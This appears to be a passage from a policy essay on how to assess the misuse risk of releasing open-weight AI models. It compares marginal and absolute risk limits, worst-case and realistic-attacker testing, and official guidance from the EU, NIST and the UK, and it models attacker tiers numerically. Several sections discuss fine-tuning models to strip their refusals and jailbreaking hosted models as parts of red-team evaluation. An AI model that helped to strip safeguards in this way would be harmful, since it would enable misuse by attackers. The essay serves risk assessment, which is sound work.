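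Something similar has happened to capabilities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested open-weight models on CVE-Bench, which measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws. The table shows four releases from 2025 that each set a new high score among the open models CAISI compared.

| Open-weight model | Tasks solved | Gain over the previous best |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7% | |
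| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0% | 9.3 points |
| gpt-oss | 42.2% | 6.2 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 8.3 points |

A rule that allowed any release adding less than ten points would have permitted all of these gains, which total almost 24 points in less than a year. Progress was less steady on another hacking test, where Kimi K2 Thinking scored below gpt-oss. These models were post-trained, but a series of increasingly strong base checkpoints could raise the baseline in the same way.

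The objection that small additions accumulate applies only to releases that extend the harmful help people can get. Releases that are worse than existing models in every relevant way add nothing, however many there are. A checkpoint that is slightly better than the alternatives is the difficult case, because its developer can truthfully call the addition small. Comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date, instead of with last month's best model, would show how much the small additions add up to.

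Another reply is to set absolute limits on risk as well as marginal ones, so that small increases can't add up past a fixed level. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a model with existing alternatives and also testing for the most dangerous help a well-resourced actor could get from its weights. If the model crosses a "red line" for a type of harm, such as biological threats, the developer suspends or postpones the release.

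The two rules conflict once another developer has published a model that the absolute rule would prohibit. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. The marginal rule then allows the more careful company to publish an equivalent model, so the least careful developer in effect sets the standard for everyone. The absolute rule still requires the careful company to hold back, even though attackers can get the same help elsewhere and researchers lose a useful model.

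Withholding a checkpoint makes the most sense when the rival model isn't equivalent, for example because it is harder to run or contains less information about the dangerous subject. If the rival is equivalent and downloadable, a second release adds little direct risk, but it may encourage other developers to take their own limits less seriously. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival is a compromise between the two rules. For a base checkpoint, that condition would mean filtering the training data more thoroughly than the rival did, or not publishing the checkpoint at all.

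## Whether to measure the realistic attacker or the worst case

Absolute and marginal limits both depend on measuring how much harmful help a checkpoint can give, and the result varies with the attacker the testers imitate. People who agree on the results for each attacker may still disagree about which result to base the release decision on.

### The case for measuring the worst case

A developer that publishes weights because it underestimated the danger can't recall them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that platforms such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which stops many casual misusers, but that a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. The opposite mistake is easier to correct, because a developer that withholds weights can publish them later. This is a reason to prefer a test that overestimates the danger to one that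 underestimates it.

However, the mistake may bring the harm forward by only a few months if another developer was about to publish an equally dangerous model. The mistake is close to permanent only if nobody else would have published a similar model.

Attack methods also improve after a release, while the weights stay the same. If an attack costs $1 million today and its cost halves every year, it would cost about $1,000 after ten years. If the cost fell by three quarters every year, it would reach $1,000 in five years. Testing what a rich attacker can do now therefore helps predict what ordinary attackers will be able to do later.

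By then, ordinary attackers will probably be able to download much better models and have little reason to use the old one. The forecast matters most for knowledge that doesn't go out of date. If developers start filtering a dangerous subject out of their training data, an old unfiltered checkpoint could remain the best source of help on that subject for years.

The third argument is that one skilled person can modify the model for everyone else. If someone spends $500 turning a base checkpoint into an assistant that never refuses, and 1,000 people use it, the modification costs 50 cents per user. Each user's total cost is F/n + v, where F is the cost of the modification, n is the number of users and v is what each user spends on running the model and checking its answers. F/n approaches zero as n grows, so a test that counts the full $500 for every attacker overstates the cost to most of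 them.

Others can use the result once one group shares it. If 50 groups could do the work and each independently had a 5% chance of sharing the result, the chance of at least one sharing it would be about 92% (1 − 0.95^50).

But sharing reduces only F. A person who downloads the finished assistant still needs hardware to run it and enough knowledge to spot its mistakes, which novices in trials often lacked. The argument also gets weaker as the modification gets more expensive. A $1 million modification costs $1,000 per user when 1,000 people use it, and a group that had spent that much would have good reason to keep it secret or charge for it. The possibility of sharing is therefore a stronger reason to test what a few hundred or a few thousand dollars can achieve than to test what a million can.

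### The case for measuring realistic attackers

The harm from a release depends on both how good the help is and how many people can act on it. Suppose testers with a million-dollar budget score 80% on a test of dangerous tasks, while novices score 10%. If only five groups in the world could repeat the testers' work, and one of them wanted to cause harm, that group would have help at the 80% level, while nearly everyone else would have help at the 10% level. Bengio and colleagues note that many users of open weights will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards.

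They add that highly motivated attackers are still a concern. One group that releases a dangerous virus could do more harm than thousands of people committing fraud, so the number of attackers is a better guide to the risk from fraud, where each case does limited harm, than to the risk from biological weapons.

People who favour realistic tests also argue that an attacker with $1 million has other options. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier, the attacker could hire an expert for about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. They could also pay to fine-tune a different open model, so publishing one more checkpoint may change very little for them.

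This argument is strong when the alternative is another downloadable model, but weaker when the alternative is hiring people. A hired specialist has to learn at least part of the plan, and may refuse to help or go to the police. A group that runs a model on its own computers avoids that risk, so the model could give it secrecy that is difficult to buy.

Overestimating the risk also does harm. If a developer withholds a checkpoint because of harmful help that almost nobody could extract from it, people lose the benefits of an open model and gain little safety. Bengio and colleagues describe developers adapting open models to minority languages and medical note-taking, and people running them on their own devices to keep sensitive data private. They say these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept.

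Defenders of worst-case testing can reply that the result doesn't have to determine whether a developer releases the model. A developer can find that a checkpoint is dangerous when used by experts and still release it because few such experts exist. In practice, though, a frightening score may be hard to ignore, particularly if the developer reports it without estimating how many people could reproduce it.

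Worst-case tests also require fine-tuning and other tampering, and Casper and colleagues warn that the computing this takes makes it hard to test the thousands of open models in circulation. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes weighing what a test reveals against the burden it imposes, and choosing the less burdensome of two equally effective tests. It also asks researchers to document how effective and how burdensome their tests are, because regulators need that information to make the comparison.

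Sometimes one measurement makes the other unnecessary. A stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can, so a low score on a thorough worst-case test means that novices can't get much harmful help either. If novices can already get dangerous help, the worst case must be at least as bad. A developer needs both tests when the worst-case score is high, because novices may not be able to get the same help, or when the novice score is low, because experts may be able to get more.

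### Comparing two models with the same attacker

This shortcut fails for marginal risk because models can improve by different amounts when fine-tuned. A new model might offer no more help than existing models to someone who uses it as released, but more help to someone who can fine-tune it.

Suppose that, on a test of dangerous tasks, a new model scores 40 as released and 60 after tuning, while an older model that anyone can download scores 45 as released and 58 after tuning.

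| Comparison | New model | Old model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as released | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| Both tuned | 60 | 58 | +2 |
| Only the new model tuned | 60 | 45 | +15 |
| Only the old model tuned | 40 | 58 | −18 |

The first two rows each describe a real attacker. Someone who can't tune models would get worse help from the new model, so they would keep using the old one and gain nothing from the release. Someone who can tune models gains two points.

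The other two rows don't describe any real attacker, because anyone who can tune one of these models can tune the other. In the third row, 13 of the 15 points come from tuning, which was already possible with the old model, and two come from the release. A critic could cite that row to make the release look dangerous, and a developer could cite the fourth row to make it look harmless.

The rule can be written as a formula. If S_new(a) is the best score that attacker a can get with the new model and S_old(a) is the best score the same attacker can get with anything already available, the release adds

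max(0, S_new(a) − S_old(a)).

A comparison between a new model and the best alternative should assume the same attacker, with the same skill, time and money to spend on each, but the method can differ. If the best alternative is a hosted model that nobody outside the company can tune, the attacker would jailbreak it instead, so the fair comparison is between the tuned new model and the jailbroken hosted one. OpenAI broke this rule when it maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open-weight rivals, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

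Base checkpoints are especially easy to compare unfairly. Suppose a base checkpoint scores 20 on a test of harmful help as released and 55 after light instruction training, while a chat model scores 45 as released and 58 with its refusals removed. The base checkpoint is 25 points behind for a person who can't modify either model, but only three points behind for a person who can. It seems safer mostly because it is awkward to use, and that difficulty disappears for everyone once somebody shares a trained copy.

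Sharing also has to count for both models. People have had more time to modify an older model, so altered copies may already be in circulation when the new one comes out. An ordinary user in the first example would then choose between 40 with the new model and 58 with the old one. Once someone shares a tuned copy of the new model, the choice would be between 60 and 58. The −18 would describe a real attacker after all, but only until that copy appears.

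A small difference between two models' scores can mislead even when the comparison is fair. If each score has a margin of error of three points, and the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is about 4.2 points (√(3² + 3²)), so a gain of two points could easily be chance. Testers may also have missed a better way to tune either model. Each tuned score is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could get, but subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a lower bound on the difference. For example, if better tuning would raise the old model to 65 and leave the new one at 60, the real difference would be −5.

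### What official guidance asks for

The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) has the most detailed official wording. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, and the code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

The code sets requirements for elicitation, the use of prompts, tools, extra computing or further training to bring out what a model can do. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of underestimating the model, and must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario".

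That second "at least" makes matching the realistic attacker a minimum. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) leaves out those words when summarising the requirement, so a reader could conclude that testers need only do as well as likely misusers. The code also requires testers to use the best available techniques, which will usually take them further than likely misusers would get.

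The code is less precise about who the misusers are, and its definition of elicitation doesn't describe them in detail. Developers write the risk scenarios themselves, so they largely decide which attackers are relevant. By contrast, the code's rules on protecting unreleased weights from theft describe one type of outside attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for attacks. That budget is close to the one OpenAI assumed for misuse of gpt-oss.

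Other parts of the code combine the two approaches. Test teams should have access to the model version with the fewest safety measures, and adequate computing and time. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Developers must add a safety margin that allows for missed capabilities and improvements after the assessment. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, and the code lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the possible sources of risk.

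A published base checkpoint would probably count as part of the model under the code, which includes versions that correspond to the most advanced one but have few or no safety measures. However, the duties in the code's safety chapter cover only a few developers. In a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, its drafters say they assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Under the act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below that threshold.

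American guidance puts more emphasis on comparison with existing tools. TechFreedom's *NIST AI 800-1 Comments* (2024) criticised the first draft of NIST's voluntary guidelines for not using the marginal analysis that NTIA had applied to open models. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) from NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute, covers only the additional risk that a model introduces and tells developers to account for the tools attackers already have.

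The draft asks testers to get the highest performance they can by adjusting prompts, adding software or fine-tuning the model. When interpreting the results, testers should account for any difference between their effort and what an attacker could put in. A team testing safeguards should have resources similar to a likely attacker's. If it has fewer, the developer can give it more access to the model or break the task into smaller parts.

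For each combination of attacker, method and harm, developers then estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The draft treats a criminal organisation and a government as separate cases even if they use the same capability, and it recommends that developers consider how many malicious actors may exist and whether they are willing and able to act. It also notes that organisations may not be able to simulate an attacker's resources or expertise accurately. It suggests starting with tests that take little effort and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are worrying or inconclusive.

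The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that identifying dangerous capabilities requires testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. Bengio and colleagues say that developers of open models should run the tests established for closed models and additional ones, because malicious users can fine-tune the weights. They discuss estimating marginal risk as one possible approach but describe the estimates as complex and dependent on context.

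These texts mostly call for testers to push a model hard first and consider later who else could do the same. That order seems sensible, since a developer has to know a capability exists before judging how far it will spread. But none of them gives a method for combining a high score and a small number of capable attackers into a single estimate of risk.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues come closest to combining the two approaches for open weights. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise that specialises in AI safety and governance, and at Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in how strict the rules are. Their framework covers only open models whose abilities in dangerous subjects approach or match those of the most advanced models, so it would probably exclude a small base checkpoint like Prelude.

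The table lists their four tiers of potential misusers. Its last column applies the tiers to a base checkpoint, which they don't do.

| Tier | Resources the framework assumes | Comparable test of a base checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Existing software, published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools; no changes to the weights | Use prompts that others have shared, or a copy that others have trained |
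| Skilled developers | One server and public tools for fine-tuning or editing models | Give it light instruction training |
| Professional teams | Engineers who can fine-tune all the weights and build systems that use tools | Add specialised data, tools and longer training |
| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, money and computing comparable to a developer's | Add large-scale reinforcement learning |

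Publishing weights exposes a model to all four tiers at once, and the developer can't choose which tiers get access. Tse and colleagues therefore say that developers should measure what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, rather than what the model does as released. They call this the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible and equate it with the worst case.

The top tier is an awkward choice of attacker because someone with resources comparable to a developer's can add a lot to a checkpoint, including private data and months of reinforcement learning. The more such an attacker adds, the less the final score depends on the checkpoint, and with enough training even a mediocre checkpoint might become dangerous. OpenAI assumed a weaker attacker for gpt-oss.

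A marginal comparison largely solves this problem, because the same attacker could apply the same training to another checkpoint. Tse and colleagues list marginal analysis alongside worst-case analysis and use it to decide how much testing a release needs. They say a model that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that matches them should get standard tests, and one well below them can get simplified tests.

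However, they don't explicitly say that both sides of the comparison need the same attacker. A developer could follow their advice by tuning its own model to find the upper envelope and then comparing the result with an untuned rival, as in the third row of the earlier table. The developer could also test a base checkpoint only lightly because, as released, it performs well below the best closed models. Measuring the checkpoint after instruction training would avoid that mistake.

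Tampering tests give only lower bounds on worst-case behaviour, not upper bounds as Tse and colleagues say. They also recommend a lower danger threshold for open models than for hosted ones, partly because more people can modify open weights. A developer that has measured the model after tampering has already accounted for modification and should not lower the threshold for that reason too, though it might still lower it because more people will have access.

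The final release decision depends on judgement. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh the model's capability, the people who might misuse it and the settings in which they might use it against society's ability to withstand the harm. Developers then place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. A green model can go straight to full release, but only if the risk from maliciously altered versions is also acceptable. A yellow model gets a restricted or staged release, and a red one is withheld until the developer has reassessed it. The framework gives no formula for combining the factors, so two developers with the same test results could choose different zones.

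### Weighting each tier by its numbers

A middle position is to estimate the added harm for each tier separately and then count each tier according to how many people in it want to cause harm. The American draft comes nearest to recommending this, since it asks for the likelihood and impact of each threat and for the number of malicious actors. In symbols, the added harm is

N₁(q₁ − p₁)H₁ + N₂(q₂ − p₂)H₂ + …

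with one term for each tier. N is the number of people or groups in the tier who want to cause harm, p and q are their chances of success without and with the release, and H is the harm a success would do. The equal-attacker rule is built in, because p and q describe the same people.

The next table uses invented numbers and, to begin with, treats every success as equally harmful.

| Tier | Would-be attackers | Chance of success without the release | Chance with the release | Added successes expected |
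|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.20 |
| Skilled developers | 100 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.30 |
| Professional teams | 10 | 10% | 12% | 0.20 |
| Well-resourced actors | 2 | 50% | 51% | 0.02 |

The release adds 0.72 expected successes. Almost none of that increase comes from the strongest attackers, because they are few and were likely to succeed anyway. On these numbers, a test that imitated only the strongest attackers would focus on the group for whom the release matters least.

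The expected harm is higher if attackers might share their work. Suppose a professional team has a 40% chance of publishing a modified copy, and that publication would raise an ordinary user's chance of success to 0.30%. Ordinary users would then account for 2.0 added successes instead of 0.2, and the total would be 2.52. Averaging over both possibilities gives 1.44 (0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 2.52), twice the 0.72 obtained by treating the tiers as separate.

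Severity can matter even more. If each success by an attacker in the top two tiers did 100 times as much harm as one by an ordinary user or skilled developer, those two tiers would account for about 98% of the added harm in the table. So this method would probably support realistic-attacker tests for fraud, but might support something close to worst-case tests for biological weapons.

Most of the data needed for a proper estimate doesn't exist. Nobody knows how many people in each tier want to cause a particular kind of harm. Police and intelligence agencies have partial figures at best, because much misuse goes undetected. Ten years without an attack from some tier would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 0.3 attacks a year (three divided by ten).

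The chances of success are even harder to measure. By the standard formula used earlier for the laboratory trial, detecting a rise from 0.10% to 0.12% would take about 340,000 people in each group. Researchers would instead have to break the task into steps, measure the model's effect on a harmless version of each, and multiply the results. Trials with novices have begun to do this for chat models, but researchers also need trials with skilled developers and professional teams, and trials in which people use base checkpoints.

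The chance that someone will share an altered copy may be the easiest part to estimate. Researchers can watch public repositories after each release and record how soon altered copies appear, how large the models are and how well they work. This would miss copies that people sell or pass around privately, so it would give only a minimum estimate of sharing.

Developers could also use ranges. If there might be anywhere from one to 100 hostile professional teams, their contribution in the example runs from 0.02 to 2 added successes. A more precise estimate is worth the effort only if the developer would choose differently at the two ends of the range. Developers could also usefully publish the figures for each tier alongside the total, because a total of 0.72 could describe many minor frauds or a small chance of a catastrophe, and people who accept one of those risks may reasonably reject the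 other.
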